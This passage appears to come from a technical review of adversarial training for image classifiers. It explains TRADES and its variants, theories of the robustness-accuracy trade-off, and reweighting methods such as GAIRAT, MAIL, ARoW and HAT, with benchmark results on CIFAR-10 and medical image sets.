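Researchers also use TRADES within other methods. Its penalty needs no labels, so they can apply it to unlabelled images. Carmon and colleagues (2019) added half a million such images to the CIFAR-10 training set and trained with a TRADES-style loss. Their network reached 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest of the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at 8/255, and 89.69% natural accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* uses a related objective in which a network trained without attacks supplies target predictions for the unlabelled images, and the penalty keeps predictions on perturbed images close to those targets.

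*Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024, changes the divergence itself. It removes an asymmetry in how training adjusts the two predictions, so that one part of the loss always stays active. It also adds information about each class as a whole, which makes the loss less dependent on individual images. With these changes, the method set what was then a record on the RobustBench leaderboard.

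A more recent proposal adds a term to the TRADES loss. AlphaGalileo's research announcement *ProbsCut* (2026) describes a loss that constrains how the network's predictions on different images relate to one another, whereas the TRADES loss treats each image separately. Its developers designed it for use with TRADES or with MART, another form of adversarial training.

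## What is gained and lost when the boundary moves away from the data

The penalty weight 1/λ determines how strongly TRADES pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a smaller network than the one in their main tests, on CIFAR-10 with ten values of 1/λ. As 1/λ rose from 0.1 to 5, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose by 24.1 points and natural accuracy fell by 9.6 points.

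| Change in weight | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per natural point lost | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 91.31% to 89.56% | 26.53% to 37.71% | 6.4 | 14% |
| 0.2 to 1 | 89.56% to 87.01% | 37.71% to 44.68% | 2.7 | 27% |
| 1 to 2 | 87.01% to 85.22% | 44.68% to 48.22% | 2.0 | 34% |
| 2 to 3 | 85.22% to 83.82% | 48.22% to 49.67% | 1.0 | 49% |
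| 3 to 4 | 83.82% to 82.90% | 49.67% to 50.25% | 0.6 | 61% |
| 4 to 5 | 82.90% to 81.72% | 50.25% to 50.64% | 0.3 | 75% |

The last column gives the share of inputs that attackers would have to perturb for the higher weight to produce fewer mistakes overall. The first increase in weight reduces total mistakes if they perturb more than one input in seven, and the last only if they perturb more than three in four.

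Returns diminish as the weight increases because boundary error can fall in two ways. An image stops being a boundary example if the network comes to classify every point in the image's perturbation ball correctly, or if it starts to misclassify the unmodified image. Between weights of 0.1 and 0.2, boundary error fell by 12.9 points and natural error rose by 1.8, so most of the reduction was a gain in robust accuracy. Between 4 and 5, boundary error fell by only 1.6 points and natural error rose by 1.2. The remaining gain of 0.39 points in robust accuracy is close to the spread of 0.33 points that Zhang and colleagues report for that measurement.

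On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, the same range of weights raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and lowered natural accuracy only from 99.41% to 99.16%, a gain of about 18 points of robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy lost. Zhang and colleagues suggest that natural accuracy fell so little because MNIST is an easier task. The difference between the datasets is smaller in relative terms, since natural error rose by about 40% on MNIST and roughly doubled on CIFAR-10.

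Researchers disagree about why natural accuracy falls. The data may make high natural accuracy and robustness incompatible, the training set may be too small, or minimizing robust error may require predictions that change less than the true labels do.

### A conflict in the data

If the most accurate classifier relies on information that an attacker can erase, no amount of data will make it robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for an artificial problem with two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. Each input has two kinds of feature:

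- one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise;
- d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of μ for the positive class and −μ for the negative class.

Suppose d is 10,000 and μ is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time. But for the positive class, the average of all the weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

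An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move that average to about −0.03, so its sign is almost always wrong. The same change cannot turn the strong feature from +1 into −1, so a classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that on these data a classifier with a natural error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. With 99% natural accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%, and with 96% it is at most 76%. The factor of 19 comes from inputs that the attacker makes indistinguishable. After the attack, a typical positive input has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to the negative class. An unmodified negative input looks the same when its strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to treat the two alike, but such positive inputs make up 95% of their class and such negative inputs only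 5% of theirs. Each point of natural error on these negative inputs therefore adds at most 19 points of robust accuracy.

The training objective determines which of these classifiers a learner finds. Tsipras and colleagues show that, when the weak features are slightly stronger, the linear classifier with the lowest hinge loss has more than 99% natural accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the robust hinge loss instead gives 95% on both. The labels in this problem are almost certain before the attack, so examples with uncertain labels do not cause the conflict between natural and robust accuracy.

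*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) derives the most robust classifiers for data with two bell-shaped classes and finds a milder conflict. If one class is more common, no classifier minimises both natural and robust error, although a single classifier does when the classes are equally common and have the same shape.

Suppose again that the stroke lengths of ones and sevens follow bell curves with means of 3 and 7 mm and standard deviations of 1 mm, and that an attacker can change each stroke by 0.8 mm. If the digits are equally common, the best threshold is 5 mm with or without the attacker. If 90% of the digits are ones, a threshold of 5.55 mm minimizes natural error and one of 5.92 mm minimizes robust error. The robust threshold is higher because the attack in effect reduces the distance between the means from 4 mm to 2.4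 mm. The curves then overlap more, and ones outnumber sevens up to a greater length. Moving the threshold from 5.55 to 5.92 mm lowers the robust error from 6.2% to 5.4% and raises the natural error from 1.2% to 1.6%.

Real images do contain fragile but informative patterns like the weak features. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, tested for them in five sets of small medical images from the MedMNIST collection:

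1. Train an ordinary network and keep the training images that it classifies correctly.
2. For each of these images, pick a class at random and perturb the image, by at most 4/255 per pixel, until the network predicts that class.
3. Relabel the image with the chosen class. To a specialist it looks unchanged but mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images only, and test it on unmodified images with their correct labels.

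Anything the new network learns that helps on the test must come from the tiny perturbations. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the network reached 59% balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across classes), compared with 11% for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST it reached 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results show that fragile patterns carry real information about the class, but not that accurate classification needs them, because more stable patterns might carry the same information. Yang and colleagues conclude from the separation between classes in standard image sets that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic". Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist, but argue that current models may still get part of their accuracy from fragile patterns, and so lose accuracy when training stops them from using those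 patterns. They also note that people, the usual example of a robust classifier, are less accurate than models on some benchmarks.

### Too few examples

Robust training can raise natural error even when the best classifier has no natural or robust error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* shows this with linear regression, where the model predicts a number as a weighted sum of features.

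Suppose there are three features and the true weights on the first two are 1 and 0. The only training example has a value of zero for both, so it gives no information about their weights. The learner chooses the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets both to 0. If we add a correctly labelled example in which the first two features equal 1 and the third is 0, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the learner sets both to 0.5.

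The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is further away. If the first feature has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The added example fit the true weights without noise, but it was not enough to determine both weights, and the learner's estimates were worse overall. Another example with a different mix of the first two features would determine both weights and remove the error.

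Adversarial training adds constraints of this kind around every training image, but they don't determine how the network behaves elsewhere. If this explains the drop in accuracy, more data should reduce that drop. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the gap in natural error between adversarial and ordinary training narrowed as the labelled training set grew.

Tsipras and colleagues had reported a different pattern, in which adversarial training improved natural accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on MNIST, but lowered it below that of ordinary training when there were more. The two findings may describe different parts of the same curve. In a 2020 theoretical study, Min and others found that the accuracy gap between the two kinds of training first widens and then closes as data are added if the attacker is weak, but remains even with infinite data if the attacker is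 strong enough to change the true answer. They checked these trends only in simulations.

Robust self-training offers a more direct test. In this method, an ordinary network labels extra images, which a second network then uses in robust training. In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's natural and robust errors are equal, and neither is higher than the natural error of the ordinary model that supplied the labels.

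For CIFAR-10, the paper used 500,000 unlabelled images and a 20-step attack with ε = 8/255:

| Training | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with standard adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
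| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raised both accuracies for both robust methods. They also helped the ordinary network, so the remaining drop in accuracy from robust training is best measured against ordinary self-training. That drop shrank from 7.9 points to 4.6 for standard adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES, so half a million images removed about 40% of it. For small perturbation radii, robust self-training had a lower natural error than ordinary training at every size of labelled training set.

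The effect on natural accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. In the same paper, some attacks rotated an image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about 10% of its size. Training on the worst of ten such changes raised robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9% and natural accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%. Robust self-training raised them further, to 75.1% and 95.8%.

### A demand for too much constancy

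The usual robust loss compares the model's answer at every point in the perturbation ball with the correct answer for the original input. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, argue that this penalises a model for following real changes in the label probabilities.

Suppose the probability that a digit is a seven rises from 0.6 at a stroke length of 4 mm to 0.9 at 4.8 mm, and an attacker can change the length by 0.8 mm. A model that outputs these probabilities is accurate at both lengths. But for a 4 mm digit, the robust loss compares the 0.6 there with the model's 0.9 at 4.8 mm, which gives a KL divergence of 0.31. The model could lower this loss by moving its two probabilities closer together, which would make them less accurate.

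Their alternative, the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), compares the model's answer at each perturbed input with the true probability there. In the example it compares 0.9 with 0.9, so the correct model has no loss. In a one-dimensional experiment with 60,000 training examples, a small network trained with SCORE came close to the true probabilities, while one trained with the usual robust loss learned smoother, incorrect ones.

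SCORE needs the true probability at every perturbed input, which nobody knows for photographs. Pang and colleagues therefore relate it to the usual loss. Let M be the usual robust loss, measured with a distance instead of KL divergence, and let C be the average over all inputs of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. Then

|M − C| ≤ SCORE ≤ M + C

Both bounds follow from the triangle inequality. The upper bound explains why lowering M helps at first. But if M falls below C, the left side starts to grow, which means the model has become smoother than the truth. In Pang and colleagues' experiment, C was about 0.12, and SCORE began to rise when M reached about that value, even though M kept falling. They suggest that this may help explain robust overfitting, but do not claim that it is conclusive.

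SCORE reconciles accuracy and robustness partly by changing what counts as a mistake. On the alternating stripes, the Bayes classifier has a SCORE of zero although an attacker can change all its predictions. The class probability at a perturbed input describes unmodified objects that look the same, and an attacked object may not share their class. A SCORE of zero would be reasonable if each perturbation changed the object's true class, but lengthening the stroke of a one from 4 to 4.8 mm does not change the digit its writer meant. If the machine then reads a seven, the letter still goes to the wrong address.

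A classifier can also be too stable, a fault called excessive invariance. For example, if someone lengthens the top stroke of a 1 until every reader sees a 7, the classifier may still predict a 1. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) examines how this fault trades off against the usual sensitivity to small changes. If ε is large enough to include changes that alter the correct label, a low robust error requires excessive invariance, because robust error counts any prediction other than the original label as a mistake.

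### How to tell the explanations apart

The three explanations make different predictions about what would happen to the loss of natural accuracy.

| Explanation | With unlimited data | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict in the data | The loss remains | One classifier that matches the best natural accuracy and is also highly robust on new images |
| Too few examples | The loss disappears | A loss that stops shrinking as the training set keeps growing |
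| Too much constancy | The loss remains with the usual robust loss but disappears with one that follows the true labels | People giving the same label to every image in nearly all perturbation balls |

The evidence for the second explanation is the strongest, because adding images reduced the loss in a controlled comparison. But more than half of the loss remained after half a million images were added, and the experiment cannot show whether more images would remove the rest. The experiment also relied on labels from an imperfect network.

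The third explanation is hard to defend for ordinary photographs at the usual ε, because people can rarely see the perturbations. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* uses the same fact against the first explanation. If people classify the images correctly and ignore the perturbations, a classifier exists that is both accurate and robust. This argument is weaker where models outperform people, because human performance doesn't show that a classifier can be robust at the models' higher accuracy. All three causes could also operate together, for example if most images have a stable label but a few are ambiguous.

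### Which classes bear the cost

An average can hide large drops in performance for some classes. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes a study in which the accuracy and robustness of adversarially trained models differed between classes. Reweighting each class's loss during training to correct these differences lowered overall performance. The survey also covers work that hypothesized, and then demonstrated, that adversarial training tends to create severe disparities between groups of data.

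The bell-curve example shows how a lower average robust error can leave one class worse off on both measures. With 90% ones and an attacker who can change each stroke by 0.8 mm, the errors for each digit are:

| Threshold | Natural error, ones | Natural error, sevens | Robust error, ones | Robust error, sevens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.55 mm, lowest natural error | 0.5% | 7.3% | 4.0% | 25.8% |
| 5.92 mm, lowest robust error | 0.2% | 13.9% | 1.7% | 38.8% |

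The more robust threshold nearly doubles the natural error on sevens and makes them easier to attack. The overall robust error falls only because ones are nine times as common as sevens.

A class can also suffer because it lies between two others. Dobriban and colleagues give an example with three classes in a row, each with a bell-shaped distribution, where the middle class makes up 30% of the data and the outer ones 35% each. Suppose the classes are ones, fours and sevens with mean stroke lengths of 3, 5 and 7 mm and standard deviations of 1 mm, and an attacker can change each stroke by 0.5 mm.

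| Machine | Natural error | Robust error | Unmodified fours read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest natural error, thresholds at 4.08 and 5.92 mm | 20.5% | 39.9% | 64% |
| Never predicts "four", threshold at 5 mm | 31.6% | 34.7% | 0% |

A four has a boundary on each side, so an attacker can often push it across one of them. Many ones and sevens are also close enough to those boundaries to be pushed across. If the classifier never predicts four, it has only one boundary, in a region where ones and sevens are rare. It then misclassifies every four, but its average robust error falls. Robust error is also lower without the middle class when the three digits are equally common (37.8% versus 41.1%), so balanced data do not guarantee equal treatment. Dobriban and colleagues also found that with three classes, a small change in the data or in ε can abruptly change the most robust classifier.

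### Larger networks and more images

Larger networks can improve both natural and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a penalty weight of 1, the WRN-34-10 that Zhang and colleagues trained had 1.6 points more natural accuracy and 4.5 points more robust accuracy than their ResNet-18. The trade-off between the two was also smaller for the larger network. Raising its weight from 1 to 6 added 2.0 points of robust accuracy for each point of natural accuracy lost, while raising the ResNet-18's weight from 1 to 5 added only 1.1.

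Additional images have also helped, including the unlabelled ones that Carmon and colleagues used in 2019. By 2022, researchers were adding generated images. Pang and colleagues used a million from a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, and replaced the KL divergence in existing methods with squared error. Their networks were among the best on RobustBench at the time for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes.

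Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks of varying robustness. Among them, a 2020 network by Wu and others had 60.04% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a 2023 network by Peng and others had 71.07%. The latter is 18 points higher than the accuracy of the original TRADES network. But even the most robust networks remain far more vulnerable than people to perturbations of the size used in these tests.

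Salvatore and colleagues looked for what separates robust networks from the rest by studying the set of all inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They started from random noise, changed it until the network's confidence exceeded 90%, and estimated how many of 3,072 possible independent directions the resulting inputs varied in.

| Inputs | Effective number of directions |
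|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | About 10 |
| Inputs that the most robust networks assign to a class | About 250 |
| Inputs that an ordinary network assigns to a class | About 3,060 |

For an ordinary network, the inputs it confidently classifies as cats extend in almost every direction, so a photograph of a dog is likely to lie close to some of them. Across the 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had confidently classified inputs that extended in fewer directions and lay farther from random noise. For the most robust networks, a few of the generated inputs looked like horses, dogs or deer. No experiment changed the number of directions on its own, so the correlation does not prove that reducing it would make a network robust.

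Moving the boundary away from the data also makes networks less confident. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks typically give the correct class a probability of 60% to 70% on the CIFAR-10 images they get right, while ordinary networks often give it 95% or more.

A large pretrained model does not remove the trade-off by itself. In *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026), a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and then adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 reached 85.04% natural accuracy and 43.60% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The 2019 TRADES network had almost the same natural accuracy, and its robust accuracy was 13 points higher, although at a slightly smaller radius.

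Wang and colleagues found that 5% of the transformer's parameters received 68% of the total gradient during adversarial training. They propose updating only these parameters and keeping the rest at their pretrained values. On the same transformer, this beat LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model with few trainable parameters, by 3.0 points in natural accuracy and 2.8 points in accuracy under PGD. Setting the selected parameters to zero reduced robust accuracy to 3.70% and natural accuracy to 29.82%. The network therefore needs them for ordinary classification too, so the experiment does not show that robustness is located in a separate part of the model.

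Other methods prioritize natural accuracy. In *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, Levi and Kontorovich (2024) doubled the number of classes, so that a network learns "cat" and "perturbed cat" separately. At test time, either answer counts as "cat". The network no longer has to fit one boundary around both kinds of image, so each boundary can be simpler. The method achieved 95.01% natural accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to that of ordinary training, and some robustness. They say that they did not aim to match the most robust networks, and that learning the additional classes can reduce robustness on some tasks.

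### Medical images and accidental changes

Robust training can also protect against unintended changes. Mouton and colleagues trained networks with TRADES on their five medical data sets, using a penalty weight of 5 and ε = 4/255. Under AutoAttack, these networks had a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, while the accuracy of ordinary networks fell almost to zero. On unmodified images, robust training lowered balanced accuracy by 2 to 12 points.

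They then tested the networks on images with blur, noise, altered contrast, compression and other corruptions. The table gives balanced accuracy for PathMNIST and for OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans.

| Data set | Training | Unmodified images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST | Ordinary | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST | TRADES | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST | Ordinary | 82.90% | 27.72% |
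| OctMNIST | TRADES | 72.60% | 60.90% |

If a hospital's images were a mixture of clean and corrupted ones, the robust network would have the higher average on PathMNIST once more than 37% were corrupted, and on OctMNIST once more than 24% were. PneumoniaMNIST was the only one of the five sets where robust training did not give the best results on corrupted images.

The ordinary networks were not specifically trained to handle these corruptions, and Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that adding corrupted images to the training data might narrow the difference. They also used artificial corruptions and images of only 32 by 32 pixels. A hospital choosing between the two networks would need results on full-size scans from other machines and hospitals.

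## How training should treat the examples nearest the boundary

Standard adversarial training and TRADES use the same perturbation radius and loss weight for every training image. Many later methods treat the images closest to the decision boundary differently. Some give these images more influence on training, because attackers can push them across the boundary most easily. Others weaken the attack on them, because keeping the boundary a full radius away from every one of them may bend it in ways that misclassify new images.

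### Weighting images by how quickly an attack succeeds

*Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (2020) introduced GAIRAT, which measures closeness by running PGD on each image and counting the steps until the network's prediction is wrong. The count κ is 0 for an image that the network already misclassifies and K, usually 10, for one that withstands the whole attack. GAIRAT multiplies the loss on the perturbed image by a weight that falls as κ rises. Yang, Kong and Kim give this version:

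w = ½ · [1 + tanh(5 · (1 − 2κ/K))]

| Steps until the prediction is wrong | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.00005 |

GAIRAT then rescales the weights within each batch to average 1. Early in training, when the boundary is not yet very informative, it gives all images the same weight.

The argument for these weights is that even very large networks lack the capacity to fit every perturbed image. In the GAIRAT paper, networks that easily fit all the unmodified CIFAR-10 training images still misclassified some perturbed ones after 100 passes through the data. As training continues, more images withstand the attack, and in an equal-weight average they outweigh the few that do not. The GAIRAT paper attributes robust overfitting to this imbalance.

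Losses such as the hinge loss already give more influence to examples near the boundary. But the paper argues that this works less well in adversarial training, because the network learns to prevent large losses on perturbed images, so the size of the loss no longer shows which images matter.

In the paper's tests on CIFAR-10 with the wide network WRN-32-10, GAIRAT raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.96% to 57.81%. Natural accuracy fell from 86.92% to 85.75%.

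### GAIRAT under stronger attacks

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) modified the PGD attack by multiplying the network's scores by 10 before computing the cross-entropy. This changes the attack's gradients but not the network's predictions. GAIRAT's accuracy under attack at the end of training fell from 53.76% to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on a network from standard adversarial training, whose accuracy rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. When each network faced the scaling that hurt it most, GAIRAT was less robust, with 43.89% accuracy against 46.73%.

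The earlier example with ones, fours and sevens suggests how rescaling can help an attacker. The attacker chose perturbation A, which had the higher cross-entropy but caused no error, over B, which would have caused one. Multiplying the scores by 10 changes the cross-entropy from 0.92 to 0.11 for A and from 0.80 to 1.35 for B, so the attacker now chooses B and succeeds. Hitaj and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's apparent gain to gradient masking. Running ordinary PGD for 200 steps barely lowered GAIRAT's accuracy, so a longer attack of the same kind would not have exposed the problem.

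Three other groups tested GAIRAT with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10: Yang, Kong and Kim; Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training*; and Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*.

| Test | Network | Standard training: PGD | Standard training: AutoAttack | GAIRAT: PGD | GAIRAT: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
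| Wang, Liu and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 48.91% | 44.90% | 54.81% | 33.35% |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | WRN-32-10 | 49.43% | 48.46% | 58.74% | 40.30% |
| Gao and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 51.16% | 48.57% | 56.29% | 32.57% |
| Yang, Kong and Kim | WRN-34-10 | 57.50% | 53.98% | 67.27% | 46.41% |

"Standard training" here means standard adversarial training. In every row, GAIRAT gains 5 to 10 points under PGD and loses 7 to 16 under AutoAttack.

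The published version of *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* concedes that GAIRAT does not defend equally well against all attacks. It argues that nobody can expect a defence trained on one attack to withstand every other, and suggests training on several. This argument applies poorly to the test by Hitaj and colleagues, because they still used PGD, with the same radius and number of steps.

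Gao and colleagues developed the reply further by comparing PGD with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which raises the probability of a wrong class instead of only lowering that of the right one. The 10,000 training images most vulnerable to one attack were not the same as the 10,000 most vulnerable to the other. GAIRAT gave about four-fifths of the training images a weight below 0.2, so it largely ignored many images that a different attack could exploit. But a mismatch between attacks cannot be the whole explanation, because when they trained GAIRAT with the Carlini-Wagner attack and tested it on the same attack, accuracy dropped just as before.

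LRAT keeps every image in training. It weights each perturbed version by how badly that version fools the network, and when those weights are small, it gives the remaining weight to the unmodified image. On ResNet-18, LRAT had 53.01% accuracy under PGD, 1.9 points more than standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it had 48.60%, compared with 48.57% for standard training, so it avoided GAIRAT's drop in accuracy but offered essentially no improvement.

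### A continuous measure of closeness

Wang, Liu and colleagues blame GAIRAT's step count, which takes only a few whole-number values and depends on the path the attack follows. On one image, PGD stalled at step 14 and had still not succeeded after 50 steps, so GAIRAT would have treated the image as safe. But a version of PGD with momentum and an adjustable step size fooled the network at step 15.

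Their method, MAIL, uses the probabilistic margin instead, which is the probability of the correct class minus that of the most likely wrong class. It is 0.2 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, zero on the boundary and negative for a wrong prediction. They measured it on either the unmodified or the perturbed image, and the perturbed image gave slightly better results. The weight is

w = 1 / (1 + e^(γ(margin − b)))

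where b is the margin at which the weight is one half and γ sets how sharply the weight changes there. MAIL has a version built on standard adversarial training, with γ = 10 and b = −0.5, and one built on TRADES, with γ = 2 and b = 0. The TRADES version applies the weight to the penalty only, so every image keeps its full clean loss.

| Training, ResNet-18 | Natural accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
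|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.86% | 48.91% | 44.90% |
| MAIL on standard adversarial training | 84.52% | 55.25% | 44.22% |
| TRADES | 84.00% | 52.66% | 48.10% |
| MAIL on TRADES | 81.84% | 53.68% | 50.60% |

The version built on standard training shows a milder form of GAIRAT's pattern, gaining 6.3 points under PGD and losing slightly under AutoAttack. The version built on TRADES gains 2.5 points under AutoAttack and loses 2.2 points of natural accuracy. On the larger WRN-32-10, it gains only 0.5 points under AutoAttack and loses 2.4 points of natural accuracy.

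The steepness of the weights may matter as much as the measure of closeness. With γ = 10 and b = −0.5, an image with a margin of −0.9 after the attack has more than 20,000 times the weight of one with a margin of 0.5. With γ = 2 and b = 0, the ratio is about three. TRADES with GAIRAT's steep weights had 44.40% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than TRADES with equal weights. These comparisons changed the measure and the steepness together, so they do not show which one caused the improvement.

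### A penalty that depends on the attacked prediction

ARoW, the method of Yang, Kong and Kim, comes from their version of the TRADES bound, which counts a changed prediction only if the new prediction is wrong. It multiplies the KL penalty by 2λ(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class after the attack, so more vulnerable examples get more weight. A larger λ means a larger penalty, unlike in the original TRADES notation.

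Yang, Kong and Kim describe ARoW as putting more regularization on less robust images. It does so relative to other images, but in their settings it doesn't penalize any image more heavily than TRADES does. On CIFAR-10, they used λ = 3 for ARoW, which gives a weight of 6(1 − p), and compared it with TRADES at a weight of 6.

| Probability of the correct class after the attack | ARoW weight | TRADES weight |
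|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 |

ARoW therefore penalizes the most vulnerable images nearly as strongly as TRADES does, and safe ones less. On CIFAR-10 with WRN-34-10, it had 87.65% natural accuracy and 55.15% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 85.86% and 54.31% for TRADES. Part of the gain came from label smoothing, which replaces the certain label in the clean loss with a slightly less certain one. Without it, ARoW had 86.83% and 55.01%.

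To see which images benefited, Yang, Kong and Kim sorted test images into groups by the probability that a network from standard adversarial training assigned to the correct class under attack. They then counted how many in each group withstood ten steps of PGD.

| Probability under attack | Robust with TRADES | Robust with ARoW |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 317 | 357 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 945 | 1,008 |
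| 0.5 to 0.7 | 969 | 1,027 |
| Above 0.7 | 3,524 | 3,529 |

Nearly all the gain came from images that were not already safe, and the lower penalty on safe images did not hurt them. ARoW also helped the class with the lowest accuracy, raising its natural accuracy from 67.10% to 74.51% and its accuracy under PGD attack from 27.10% to 31.05%.

### Weaker attacks near the boundary

Friendly adversarial training stops the attack soon after the prediction becomes wrong, instead of continuing to the highest loss it can find. If the prediction never becomes wrong, the attack runs for its full number of steps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed this method in the 2020 paper where they also proposed an alternative to the TRADES bound. In the earlier PGD example, the attack shortened a 7 mm seven to 6.4 mm and then to 6.2 mm. Friendly training would use the 6.4 mm seven, because that was the first length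 the machine misclassified.

The method measures closeness with the same step count as GAIRAT but uses it in the opposite way, stopping the attack earliest on the images closest to the boundary. This is meant to keep the network from learning from extreme perturbations that damage natural accuracy. In experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, it raised ResNet-18's natural accuracy from 84.86% to 87.97% and lowered its AutoAttack accuracy from 44.90% to 43.90%. On WRN-32-10, natural accuracy rose by 1.9 points and AutoAttack accuracy again fell by 1 point.

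Training can weaken the attack on an example and still give that example more weight. *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* combined the two, giving the most weight to images whose attack had stopped earliest. This produced 88.59% natural accuracy and 56.21% accuracy under 20-step PGD, both higher than for standard adversarial training. However, the PGD figure is weak evidence of robustness, because GAIRAT's accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

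Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) gives each image its own perturbation radius. Ding, Sharma and others proposed it in 2020 to estimate each image's distance to the boundary and increase that distance directly. A 7 mm seven that lies 0.5 mm from the boundary would start with a radius of about 0.5 mm instead of 0.8 mm, and the radius would grow as the boundary moved away. A misclassified image has no margin to enlarge, so MMA trains on it unmodified.

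MMA heavily favours natural accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that MMA has 85.50% natural accuracy and 37.20% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with 83.50% and 49.89% for standard adversarial training with averaged network weights. MMA's natural accuracy is therefore 2 points higher, but its accuracy under attack is 12.7 points lower.

### Preventing excessive margins

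Helper-based adversarial training (HAT) keeps the attack unchanged and adds a second kind of example. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, who proposed it in 2022, argued that adversarial training pushes the boundary further from some images than robustness requires, which lowers natural accuracy. HAT creates a helper example for each image without measuring how close the image is to the boundary. If x′ is the perturbed version of image x, the helper is x + 2(x′ − x), which lies in the same direction from x but twice as far away. HAT labels the helper with the class that a network trained without attacks predicts for x′, and adds the cross-entropy on the helper to the TRADES loss.

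If the attack shortens a seven's stroke from 7 mm to 6.2 mm, the helper example has a stroke of 5.4 mm. If the ordinary network classifies the 6.2 mm version as a one, HAT trains the new network to classify the 5.4 mm version as a one too. This makes the new network's boundary less likely to move below 5.4 mm, and the network can still protect the seven against the full 0.8 mm change.

Yang, Kong and Kim measured 86.98% natural accuracy and 54.63% under AutoAttack for HAT on CIFAR-10, improvements of 1.1 and 0.3 points over TRADES. On CIFAR-100, HAT gained 0.35 points under AutoAttack but lost 1.8 points of natural accuracy. The gains on CIFAR-10 were also uneven across classes. The lowest class accuracy fell from 67.10% with TRADES to 65.40% with HAT on unmodified images, and from 27.10% to 24.20% under PGD.

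### Images the network already gets wrong

A misclassified image can also lie close to the boundary. Making its prediction more stable does not reduce robust error, because the image already counts as an error without an attack. The TRADES penalty still encourages this stability because it does not depend on the label. It is zero whenever the prediction is constant throughout the perturbation ball, even if that prediction is wrong.

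The penalty can also counteract the clean loss. Suppose the network gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.2 on the unmodified image and 0.1 on the perturbed one. The table shows how strongly each part of the loss pushes the correct class's lead over the other class's score. Positive numbers increase that lead, and both methods have a penalty weight of 6.

| Part of the loss | Push at the unmodified image | Push at the perturbed image |
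|---|---|---|
| TRADES, clean loss | +0.80 | 0 |
| TRADES, penalty | −0.78 | +0.60 |
| MART, loss on the label | 0 | +1.80 |
| MART, penalty | −0.58 | +0.48 |

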